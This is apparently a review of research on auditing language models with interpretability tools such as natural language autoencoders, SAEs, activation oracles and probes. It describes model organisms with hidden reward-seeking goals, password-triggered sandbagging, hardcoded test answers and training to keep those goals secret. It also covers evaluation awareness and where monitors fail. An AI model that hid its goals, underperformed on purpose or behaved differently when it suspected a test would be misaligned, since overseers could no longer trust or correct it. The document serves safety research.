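More training doesn't appear to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In Lek and colleagues' reruns, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. In the Carthage study, the share of the normally trained NLA's claims that were true fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. The studies used different models and AI judges, which may explain why the trends differ, but none found that better reconstruction made the text more truthful.

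*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested the obvious remedy, which is to reward true claims directly, using an AI judge. When the reward applied throughout training, the text became vague. For a snippet about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the NLA trained with the added reward referred to a "likely university setting". Applying the reward only in a short final phase made claims more accurate with little added vagueness. But the judge could check only claims about the text and its likely continuation. It gave no credit or penalty for claims about the model's inner state, which are the ones an overseer most needs to trust.

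### When the question suggests the answer

An activation oracle can also give a plausible answer by drawing on the reader's question without using the activation. This can happen because researchers train oracles on pairs of questions and answers. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict nearby words.

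Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and asked one about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks. It invented an explanation about a memorable brand name. Simple rewording, such as changing "Why did the assistant answer with this?" to "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", also shifted the oracles' scores by about ten points in either direction. The researchers had trained these oracles on a single narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

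NLAs also produce false claims, but the reader doesn't suggest those claims by asking a question. An NLA explanation that mentions grader bias unprompted is therefore better evidence than an oracle's "yes" when the reviewer has just asked about it. A reviewer who has only an oracle could also ask about a goal that the model almost certainly doesn't have, such as promoting a brand of butter. If the oracle answers yes to that too, its first answer is very weak evidence.

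### Auditing the chocolate model

The best evidence that NLA text can help an overseer comes from audits of the planted reward-seeking model that adds chocolate to recipes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an investigator agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, different sets of tools, and another AI model graded its reports. According to Anthropic, when agents had no access to the target model's training data, they found the root cause in 12% to 15% of audits with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help, with or without the training data.

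This is a real gain, but at least 85% of the audits with an NLA still failed. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours agents found. It mainly helped them connect a behaviour they had already seen to its cause. Like AuditBench, the experiment included no sound models, so it can't measure false alarms.

The researchers trained the NLA on general text that did not mention the fabricated Oxford paper, but they made it from copies of the flawed model, which had learned about the paper. The verbalizer may therefore have drawn on information in its own weights as well as on the activation. This matters little to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but much more to someone who wants to know whether the model's activations represented graders when it suggested chocolate.

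The NLA gave no benefit to agents that were given the pretraining data, which contained the fabricated documents. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and the researchers describe the NLA as almost a distraction from this strategy. Agents given all of the training data did worse because they assumed the flaw came from later training and mostly searched there. The NLA did help these agents. An NLA therefore seems most useful when the overseer has no better source or is looking in the wrong place.

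The reader's own ability also matters. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess facts about the people who wrote various texts, such as their native language. It guessed better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the texts, under almost all of 32 wordings of the question. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, saw only the texts and did far better than Qwen3-8B did with either source. An overseer less capable than the target model may therefore gain more from an NLA than a more capable one, though the experiment included no human readers.

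### Did the pressure change the answer?

Overseers often need to know why a model did something. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood asked two open models survey questions with and without pressure towards a particular answer, such as a claim that most people had chosen it. Sood then tested whether a simple word-based classifier could recover three facts from the NLA text. The classifier's score was the chance that it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

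The classifier scored 0.98 or above at identifying the model's answer, and 0.81 or above at identifying the direction of the pressure where Sood could measure it. But it scored only 0.58 to 0.60 at identifying whether the pressure had changed the answer. On one set of questions, a probe on the same activations scored 0.77, compared with 0.58 for the classifier using the text, so the activations held information that the description left out. Scores were higher on a second dataset, but it had only 32 distinct claims, which may have made the task easier.

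Sood also tested how well an AI judge reads this text. He planted a word in every description where the pressure had worked and in none of the others, and the judge missed it. An AI overseer that reports finding nothing in an NLA's output may therefore have missed something that was there.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with unplanned behaviour. In one example, a model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters. AI readers asked to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour did no better with NLAs, activation oracles or SAEs than with the conversation alone. The tools corrected some predictions but made others wrong. The NLA text explicitly named the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that did change a model's behaviour.

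### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to estimate how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each response and had an AI grader read the NLA text for each token. If the grader found a reference to being evaluated in any of the 50 texts, they counted the whole transcript as "aware".

Anthropic reports that 26% of transcripts from a standard coding benchmark counted as aware by this rule, as did 16% from a test of destructive behaviour while coding. The rate was below 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai and 4% for ordinary coding transcripts. That 4% was two transcripts out of 50, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated 4% as an approximate noise floor, but with only 50 transcripts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to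 14%.

The researchers call the "any of 50" rule arbitrary, and the choice of 50 strongly affects the result. If the grader wrongly flags a share *p* of descriptions, and its errors are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging a transcript is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰.

With descriptions of 50 tokens per transcript, an error rate of 0.1% per description would cause 5% of transcripts to be flagged, and a rate of 1% would cause 39% to be flagged. At the 0.1% rate, describing 200 tokens would raise the share flagged from 5% to 18%. The increase would be smaller if errors on neighbouring tokens are not independent, which is probably the case.

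The rule can also miss awareness. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the model openly said it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion, apparently because 50 tokens from a very long response rarely included the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rate only to compare conditions and warn against reading it as a probability. A rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

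Such comparisons came out as expected. The measure rose when the researchers steered the model towards awareness and fell when they steered it away. Making the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in every case. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but objects that none of these checks shows that the state is a belief. A state that represented artificial-sounding prompts or the format of a benchmark would respond in the same way. This objection seems right. An overseer can use the measure to find evaluations that look like tests to the model, but has much weaker evidence of what the model believes about them.

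### Rules for reading NLA text

When reading plain-language explanations of activations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust themes more than specific claims, give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens, and look for confirmation from another method.

The first two rules have some support. Themes were more accurate than details, and claims about the final token's context were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims in a given description were true.

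Repetition can still mislead, because neighbouring readings aren't independent and a verbalizer with a fixed bias would repeat the same mistake. The first rule also creates a problem for the omelette reviewer, because the one useful claim in the NLA text, about grader bias, is riskier to trust than the theme of an unusual recipe.

The third rule is the most convincing in practice. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA text referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before the model wrote any Russian, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They confirmed this by finding examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

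In another case, a tool gave the wrong answer to a sum, and the model reported the right one without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. A second method supported their account that the model had worked out the sum beforehand and relied on its own result. A reviewer who saw only the description that mentioned deception could easily have reached a more alarming conclusion.

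The researchers could also edit a description and feed the change back into the model. Replacing a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with one on "mouse" changed the end of the couplet about half the time. This is evidence that the description captured something the model used, although it doesn't confirm every sentence in the description.

This evidence covers only the text of the explanations and the people who developed the method. The accuracy figures cover only claims about the input, because there are no known correct answers for checking claims about a model's thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not test whether other readers judge models better when they follow the rules, or whether readers can still follow them when a specific false claim is more interesting than a true theme.

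### How people read fluent reasoning

Two experiments with people show how misleading fluent explanations can be. Both used reasoning text, not descriptions of activations.

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether 80 people with university degrees could tell how the sentences in models' reasoning about simple maths problems depended on one another. For each question, the researchers marked a target sentence and four earlier ones. Only one of the four, when deleted, made the model write a different target sentence. Participants saw the new sentence and had to pick which deletion had produced it.

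Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Education and experience with AI made no clear difference. Even on questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

One problem involved a man running 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though many readers would probably pick the earlier sentence that gave the distance. The test measures what determines the model's next sentence, which is not always what determines its final answer, so the 29% score may understate how well people understand the logic of a solution. But overseers make the same kind of judgment that these participants got wrong when they explain a model's behaviour by pointing to a sentence in its reasoning.

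In the second experiment, Park, Deng and colleagues (*Critical or Compliant?*, 2025) showed 800 people one moral scenario each, with an image, a model's verdict and the model's reasoning. They planted errors in some of the reasoning and varied its tone by adding words such as "might" or "definitely". They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error and whether they would trust the system.

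| Tone | Participants who reported an error | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 2.70 |

A confident tone made people report fewer errors without making them trust the system more, so asking reviewers how much they trust a tool would not reveal the effect. The reporting rates appear to include reasoning with no planted error, because participants reported errors in about 58% of the flawed explanations overall. Part of the drop could therefore be fewer false alarms. But the effect was largest when the reasoning left out a necessary step, which suggests that a confident tone also made people miss real errors.

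Claims in NLA descriptions are often unhedged, even when false, so human reviewers might scrutinise them too little. Adding "might" to every sentence would be a poor solution, because hedges help readers choose between claims only if they appear more often on false ones.

Omissions were the hardest errors to notice. Participants caught 39% of them, compared with 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details. Sood's NLA texts had this kind of gap. They described the pressure and the answer but seldom the link between them. AI verifiers were also worst at spotting omissions. They found 31% with a general prompt and 79% with one that listed the types of error to look for. A prompt aimed at omissions raised this to 90%, but the verifiers then also reported errors in half of the sound explanations.

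## Why do AI investigators gain so little from accurate tools?

An investigator agent has to find evidence as well as read it. AuditBench measures how much internal evidence helps agents do both, and the gain is usually small, even when a tool's output points clearly to the flaw. Every investigator and reader in the experiments below is an AI system, so the results may not carry over to human auditors.

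### Fifty-six target models, one investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. One copy gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Another favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another passes off hardcoded test answers as solutions to impossible programming problems.

Each of the 14 behaviours has four target models. Two learned the behaviour from sample conversations and two from 40,000 invented documents describing it. In each pair, one model was then trained on replies that keep the behaviour secret, and the other was given a stricter form of secrecy training, called KTO, which also penalised confessions.

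The investigator agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It submitted its ten guesses after writing 25,000 tokens, and another AI model graded them. The researchers ran 16 audits for every combination of target model and tool, for a total of 896 per tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues first reported about 37%, but later found that faulty data caused some KTO models to continue past the end of their replies and write the user's next message. They retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments.

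The best extra tool, scaffolded text completion, used only black-box evidence. A helper model writes 20 or 100 text openings, the target model continues them, and the investigator receives all the results. This raised the investigator's success rate to 58.0%. Two similar tools, in which the target model writes the user's messages or continues a reply that the helper has begun, reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

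The five internal tools were SAE features, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on how the target model was trained.

| Source of the behaviour | Secrecy training | Average change in success with an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Standard | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Standard | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
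| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

Each row covers only 14 target models, so the two losses could be due to chance. The gain in the first row may be slightly inflated, because the researchers tuned their tools on twelve of the models with standard secrecy training and none of those with KTO. Results in that row also varied widely between tools. Steering towards honesty did 11 points worse than chat alone, which means the other four internal tools averaged about 51%. Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% on the same models.

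The length of the evidence package can't fully explain the difference, because the most successful packages were long too. A large batch from scaffolded text completion contains 100 continuations of up to 128 tokens each. But with that tool, the investigator could give the helper model a hint about what to explore. The SAE, logit-lens and oracle tools took no instructions and always returned readings from the same 50 prompts, many of them questions about secrets, such as "What are you not allowed to say?" An investigator that began to suspect cheating in code couldn't check which features were active while the model was writing code.

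### Testing a tool without an investigator

Full audits are expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues used two quicker tests while developing their tools. In one, they put all of a tool's outputs into a single prompt, and Haiku 4.5 made ten guesses without talking to the target model. In the other, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 each output with a description of the true behaviour, and it assessed whether the output would help an auditor who didn't know the answer. A tool passed for a given target model if at least 10% of its outputs counted as strong evidence.

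Tools that did well on these tests often failed to improve the audits, a problem called the tool-to-agent gap. One reason is that Sonnet 4.5 had the answer when it judged the tools in the tests. A label about programming contests looks revealing to a judge with the information that the model cheats on test cases, but an auditor without it may see many other labels that look just as promising.

The ten-guess test removes this advantage, but it gives the reader no other task. It therefore can't show what an investigator loses by following up a tool's output instead of its own ideas, or whether the tool reveals anything that a short chat wouldn't.

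The quick tests also used less evidence for SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles. They used readings from one prompt, "What is your goal?", while the investigator received readings from 50. A tool could therefore pass the quick tests and still overwhelm the investigator with the larger volume of readings.

Anthropic built an open version of a model that exploits reward-model biases. Simple black-box methods failed to uncover the model's objective, but an SAE feature related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited the biases. The researchers had not run an auditing game, so they were unsure whether finding this feature would have helped an auditing team.

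### Tools left unused

One cause of the gap is that agents don't make enough use of good tools. Without the scaffold, the investigator had to write its own openings for text completion, and in two thirds of the runs that offered this tool it never did so. But non-use can't be the whole explanation. If the remaining third of runs had succeeded as often as runs with the scaffolded version, and the rest as often as runs with chat alone, the overall rate would have been

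1/3 × 58.0% + 2/3 × 35.5% = 43.0%.

Agents with the unscaffolded tools succeeded in only 34.5% to 35.0% of runs, so those that used text completion probably gained little from it, perhaps because they tried too few openings or poor ones. Agents also used prefilling badly. This tool lets them write the start of the target model's reply, but they often chose words the model would probably have used anyway. The scaffold helps because it supplies many varied inputs.

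The investigator's system prompt may have contributed. It included the instruction "Do not spend turns using a tool just because it exists." This is reasonable advice for an expert who already knows what each tool can do, but it may have encouraged Haiku 4.5 to keep chatting.

### False leads

Noisy evidence can also distract an agent from questions that would have worked. Sheshadri and colleagues gave some agents the results of Petri, a program that holds many test conversations with a model and summarises the most worrying ones. Agents that read the 50 summaries questioned the target model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised.

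The summaries helped with some behaviours but hurt with others. In 41 of 64 runs, agents with the summaries identified the models that defer to mistaken users, compared with 17 for chat alone. But they identified the models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. Their overall success rate was 30.9%, nearly five percentage points below chat alone. Petri's summaries are black-box evidence, so interpretability evidence is not the only kind that can distract agents.

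Steering towards honesty lowered success the most, to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The agent noticed the difference from the normal replies and investigated it.

In the imaginary omelette package, the steered reply "I add chocolate because it rates well" could be a false confession of this kind. To judge it, the reviewer would need to know how often the same steering makes a sound model give such a confession, and AuditBench can't show that rate.

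### From evidence to a hypothesis

Agents sometimes saw the right evidence and still missed the behaviour. For the model that hardcodes test cases, the SAE output included the label "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". Agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles and coding and did not check for hardcoded answers. For a model that becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation continues, Petri's summaries described the change directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

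SAE labels worked much better on a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. The labels concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and they led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias became clear.

The two cases may differ in how easily a label suggests a test. Asking the model about regulation is enough to bring out a bias against regulation, but a label about programming contests doesn't suggest giving the model an impossible problem and checking whether it cheats.

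The SAE success is also less impressive in context. Activation oracles exposed the same behaviour in 14 of 16 runs, and two scaffolded black-box tools did so in 15. This target model was one of the twelve the researchers had used to tune the SAE filter. Averaged over all behaviours, SAEs helped little on any of the four types of target model.

No internal tool helped with the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers. But when a scaffolded tool made the target model write the user's side of conversations, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. Agents with this tool identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one of the two models with standard secrecy training, and in 14 of 16 on the other. Agents could easily act on the tool's output by claiming to work at Anthropic and seeing how the replies changed.

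### Filtering as a packaging choice

Sheshadri and colleagues found raw internal evidence too long and noisy for agents to use directly. To decide which SAE labels to keep, they had Haiku 4.5 score the labels at each token from 0 to 1 on how well they formed a specific theme. Of the eleven cut-offs they tried, 0.4 worked best, because lower ones let through too much noise and higher ones removed too many tokens. This was a fairly lenient filter, since the scoring guide described 0.4 to 0.6 as a mixture of features with a weak theme.

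For the logit lens, the researchers compared the middle layer's prediction of the next word with the final layer's. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(w) log[p(w)/q(w)],

where *p*(*w*) and *q*(*w*) are the probabilities that the two predictions give to word *w*. It is zero when the predictions are identical. Among cut-offs from 1 to 15, the best was 12, which keeps only tokens where the predictions differ greatly. Where they agree, the logit lens adds little to what the reply already shows.

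The researchers chose these settings using the strong-evidence test rather than full audits. That test doesn't reliably predict an agent's success, so a different cut-off might suit the investigator better. An easily distracted agent might need a stricter filter, while one that can search a long list might do better with a looser one.

A filter can also remove the clue an investigator needs. Haiku 4.5 was told to reject themes about AI systems or an assistant's communication style. This removes many labels that would appear for any chatbot, but several of AuditBench's behaviours, including constant flattery, are matters of style. In the omelette package, the filter would probably keep "chocolate in recipes" but might reject a label about how AI models are trained.

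### Anthropic's earlier agents

Interpretability tools looked more useful in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). Its investigator agent could use them, chat with the target model and search the model's training data by meaning. The target model had a hidden goal, much like the chocolate model's. In one run, the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. The researchers found that interpretability and the data search were key to the agent's success.

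Several things could explain the difference from AuditBench. The target model had learned from invented documents, as had the AuditBench models on which internal tools helped most. The agent could also search the training data for evidence supporting a hypothesis. Finally, the researchers had developed their agent on the same auditing game they used to test it, so its success there may not be representative.

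Even with these advantages, a single agent won only 13% of the time, and agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. If the runs were independent and the pooling step always recognised a correct answer, the success rate with *n* agents would be

1 − (1 − 0.13)ⁿ,

which is 43% for four agents and 75% for ten. With more than four, a result of 42% would suggest that the agents made similar mistakes or that the pooling step missed some correct findings.

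Anthropic also warns that its agents sometimes struggled in ways people wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation. A tool that doesn't help such an agent might therefore still help a human auditor.

### Readings placed beside the replies

If agents neglect their tools, one remedy is to show them some output before they ask for it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) did this in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, a study of biased medical answers. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients.

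The auditor, Gemma 4 31B, began with ten of the target model's answers. In the conditions with internal evidence, each answer came with a reading. The auditor could then question the target model for up to 15 turns and request further readings, each of which used two turns. An AI judge scored the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5. The researchers ran three audits of each of the 163 target models in each condition.

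The readings came from SAEs, honesty steering or the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens. The Jacobian lens multiplies a middle-layer activation *h* by a matrix *J*, which estimates how a small change in that layer affects the final layer on average, before converting the result into words:

scores = *WJh*, compared with *Wh* for the logit lens.

All three kinds of reading improved the average score for the race bias, but honesty steering lowered the score for the age bias by 0.21 points. The race bias was the easiest to find without internal evidence. When the target models chose the biased answer, their written reasoning relied openly on the patient's race 79% of the time, compared with 44% for gender and 9% for age. As in AuditBench, internal evidence helped most on the easiest targets.

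In one case, a false clue led the auditor away from the model's real bias. Without internal evidence, the auditor had noticed that an age-biased model favoured the most aggressive treatment, and it scored 3.11 on average. With honesty steering, it scored 1.00 in every audit. One of the ten opening questions described a patient who had started valproic acid, and the steered reply wrongly referred to lithium. The auditor guessed that the model was biased towards prescribing lithium for bipolar disorder, and in one audit it used its whole budget on this idea. It did not test the effect of the patient's age in any of the three audits.

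The Jacobian lens was more helpful on a model with the race bias. The target model had chosen the lowest dose for a 35-year-old Asian man, and the lens reading included "Asians", "ethnicity", "minimal" and "smaller". The auditor cited these words and identified underdosing, which raised its average score from 3.44 to 4.44. The target model had already written in its reasoning that the patient's Asian origin might affect his metabolism, so the reading mainly helped the auditor state the bias more precisely.

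The auditor in this study also left much of its budget unused. Wang and colleagues encouraged it to use most or all of its 15 turns, but without internal evidence it used only 3.4 on average. It requested SAE readings in 61% of audits that offered them, the Jacobian lens in 56% and steering in 25%. Showing some output at the start guarantees that the auditor sees it, but doesn't make the auditor investigate further.

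### Would a stronger investigator do better?

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. A stronger investigator might choose better inputs, abandon false leads sooner and think of more hypotheses. But all of their audits used Haiku 4.5, so they haven't yet tested this.

The closest evidence comes from a different task. Karvonen and colleagues found no gain from interpretability tools when AI readers predicted the effects of prompt edits. This held for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. There was also no gain after Claude Fable 5 spent a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool. However, the readers couldn't question the target model, and most of the behaviours were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes, with no deliberate concealment.

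The tools sometimes helped. For the code with misleading parameter names, the NLA text described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the reader predict the effect of renaming the parameters. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of what the tools described was already visible in the transcript. Readers also often had thousands of tokens of output with nothing that directly addressed the question. The researchers suggest that future investigations separate information in the transcript from information that only the tools provide.

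A stronger investigator may interpret internal evidence better, but it may also learn more from the conversation and so need the tools less. The NLA did help Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit the chocolate model, but that experiment used a different tool and target model from AuditBench, so it doesn't show whether the tool helped because the agent was stronger. A direct test would repeat AuditBench with weaker and stronger investigators and measure how much the tools help each one compared with chat alone.

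## Do people judge a model better when they can see inside it?

Every investigator in AuditBench was an AI agent, and people may use interpretability tools differently. Human researchers have used such tools in two auditing games. Most teams in one game found the planted flaw, and the only team in the other did badly. Neither game had enough teams to show how much the evidence from inside the model helped. Controlled experiments have tested more people, but on simpler tasks than an audit.

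### Four teams and one hidden objective

The target model in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the same hidden motive as the chocolate model. As with that model, researchers trained it to exploit only 47 of the 52 reward-model biases it had learned about. It also exploited the other five, which suggests a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just 47 separate habits. At first it readily revealed this aim, so the researchers also trained it not to reveal it.

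Four teams of researchers who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model. They had different levels of access to the model and its training data, and one team had no training data. After an open-ended investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and a list of other things the model did for the same reason. Three teams answered correctly, but the team without training data did not.

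Auditors got some good clues from ordinary questioning. When they asked the model to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When they started its reply with a fake private note, it sometimes revealed that it was taking care not to mention reward models. But the successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the small set of training documents that described the biases. They could then read the list there or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject.

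One researcher on the fastest team used an SAE to find these documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence describing the assistant as an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then looked through the active features. One of them responded to training text about reward-model biases, so the SAE seemed to have extracted information hidden in the model.

The organisers later typed the same sentence into a semantic search tool, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, and it found the documents just as well. The sentence and the documents were both about unintended behaviour in AI systems, so the auditor could have found the documents without looking inside the model.

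A further test favoured the SAE. Searching the training data for text similar to the model's chocolate omelette recipe only returned more recipes. The features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model bias, and the researchers switched these on and off to show that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. However, the researchers already knew the answer, and an auditor who didn't might overlook these features among the many about cooking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' AI agents reported no such feature when they audited the chocolate model.

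### Why four teams are too few

Anthropic concludes that access to the training data was crucial in this game, but advises against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison between teams. If one of four equally able teams was going to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without data. Giving a tool to two of the four teams would not have helped much, because even if both succeeded and the other two failed, the chance of that pattern arising by luck would be one in six.

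The game says even less about the internal tools. In the 90-minute success, the SAE was useful because it led the auditor to training documents, so its contribution depended on having the data. Separating the two would take teams with neither resource, with data only, with tools only and with both. For auditors who already have the data, the tools are worth

success rate with both − success rate with data only.

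This difference could be close to zero even if the tools were very useful to auditors without data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar pattern with AI agents, which gained nothing from an NLA when they could easily find the relevant documents.

Measuring such a difference takes a lot of teams. Suppose internal tools raise a team's chance of success from 50% to 75%, which would be a large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter would need about

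(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.25² = 55

teams in each group, or 110 in total. Few organisations could recruit that many teams of specialists, which is one reason to repeat auditing games with AI agents.

### Auditors who distrusted a correct probe

Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game had only one team of three or four auditors, but it included sound models as well as flawed ones. In the first phase, the auditors could read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. In the second, they could also train the models.

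| Model | Truth | Deception probe | Auditors' credence in sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | High scores on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one hacking test | Failed the auditors' checks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound | Set off by harmless habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound | High against a small baseline | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound | No consistent rise | 95% | 95% |

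The auditors were right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. In the first phase, they wrote that they were confident Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Cedar imitated a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, so its transcripts showed only the ordinary mistakes of a weaker model. But Cedar's probe scores were high at both a middle layer and the final layer, compared with ordinary chat and with a reference model the auditors knew to be sound. The auditors noticed this warning sign but did not trust the probes enough to change their verdict.

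This resembles the tool-to-agent gap that Sheshadri and colleagues found in AI investigators, except that the readers here were human specialists. The specialists had good reason to doubt their probes. They had trained them on true and false statements that a model made while playing an honest or dishonest character, and such probes might not respond to deliberate underperformance. To check, they told each model to underperform and looked for a rise in its probe scores. Oak's scores didn't rise, so they rightly ignored its probe.

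The false alarms were harder to deal with. Baobab used too many double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, and both habits set off the probe. The auditors could see this but could not separate it from any sign of sandbagging. Maple's scores looked high only because the auditors had compared them with a small set of conversations, and the difference disappeared with a larger, more varied set. An auditor who treated every high score as proof would have caught Cedar but also accused Baobab and Maple.

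The rules also barred arguments that compared one suspect model with another, to imitate the evaluation of a single model. No other model had scores as consistently high as Cedar's, but the auditors could not use that fact. A reviewer who sees many models over a year could record their scores and use them as a baseline.

Taylor and colleagues think a closer look at which tokens set off the probes could have made the auditors more confident in some of the probes. This would change the evidence package, not the tool. They formed this view when they already knew which models were guilty, so it still needs to be tested with auditors who don't know.

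Black-box evidence misled the auditors more than the probes did. Yew was a copy of the weak reference model, padded with layers that did nothing, so it looked larger than it was. The auditors expected a larger model to perform better, so they took Yew's ordinary failures as signs of sandbagging. An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts argued that Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test was suspiciously close to 50%. The auditors recognised that Cedar was sandbagging only after they trained it on a single worked example, which greatly improved its test results.

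The auditors' probability estimates were also less accurate than answering 50% for every model, which would have given an average squared error of 0.25. Theirs was 0.63 in the first phase and 0.45 in the second, counting the truth as 1 for a guilty model and 0 for a sound one. The auditors may have exaggerated their confidence to meet the game's 90% rule for guilty models. The game also had only five models and one team, too few to estimate rates of hits or false alarms reliably.

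### Pictures of what a network detects

Research on image classifiers provides more controlled evidence on format. However, the human participants had to predict how one part of a network would respond to a picture, not judge whether a model was safe.

Feature visualisation is a common tool in this research. A program starts with an image of random noise and adjusts the pixels until the image activates a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible. This synthetic image is meant to isolate what that part detects. A simpler method is to show the natural photographs that activate the same part most. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared the two methods. Participants studied a set of reference images and chose which of two new photographs would activate that part strongly.

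| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% (chance) |
| Synthetic images | 82% |
| Natural photographs | 92% |

The ten participants were also faster with photographs, by about 3.7 seconds on correct answers, and were more often highly confident when they were right. Experience didn't seem to matter in a second experiment with 23 people, where those familiar with this type of network did no better than the others.

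The second experiment also varied the number of reference images. With one strongly activating image, participants were right 73% of the time for photographs and 64% for synthetic images. With nine strongly activating images and nine that barely activated the feature, the figures were 91% and 72%. More images made participants more accurate, whereas more information had only made Slovic's horse-race handicappers more confident. The extra strong images gave participants more chances to work out what those images had in common, and the weak images showed them what the feature ignored. Three participants said the weak images were important to their decisions.

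The task suited photographs because participants could compare them with other photographs. The researchers had also chosen the new photographs from the extremes of activation to make the answers as clear as possible. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a harder task that required participants to know which part of a photograph mattered. They made two copies of a photograph, covered a different patch in each, and asked which copy would still activate the feature more strongly.

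Online participants were right 60% of the time without reference images and about 67% of the time with synthetic images. They did about as well with photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture, so photographs no longer had a lead, and no format added more than about seven percentage points. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and also found no format clearly better than the others.

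People therefore found it much easier to recognise what a feature responds to than to predict the effect of a change. Karvonen and colleagues' AI readers had similar difficulty predicting the effects of edits to prompts. The omelette reviewer also has to predict the effect of a change. Recipes that activate a chocolate feature would make the feature easy to recognise, but would not show whether the model would still add chocolate if its answer did not appear to be graded.

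### Reading concepts and correcting them

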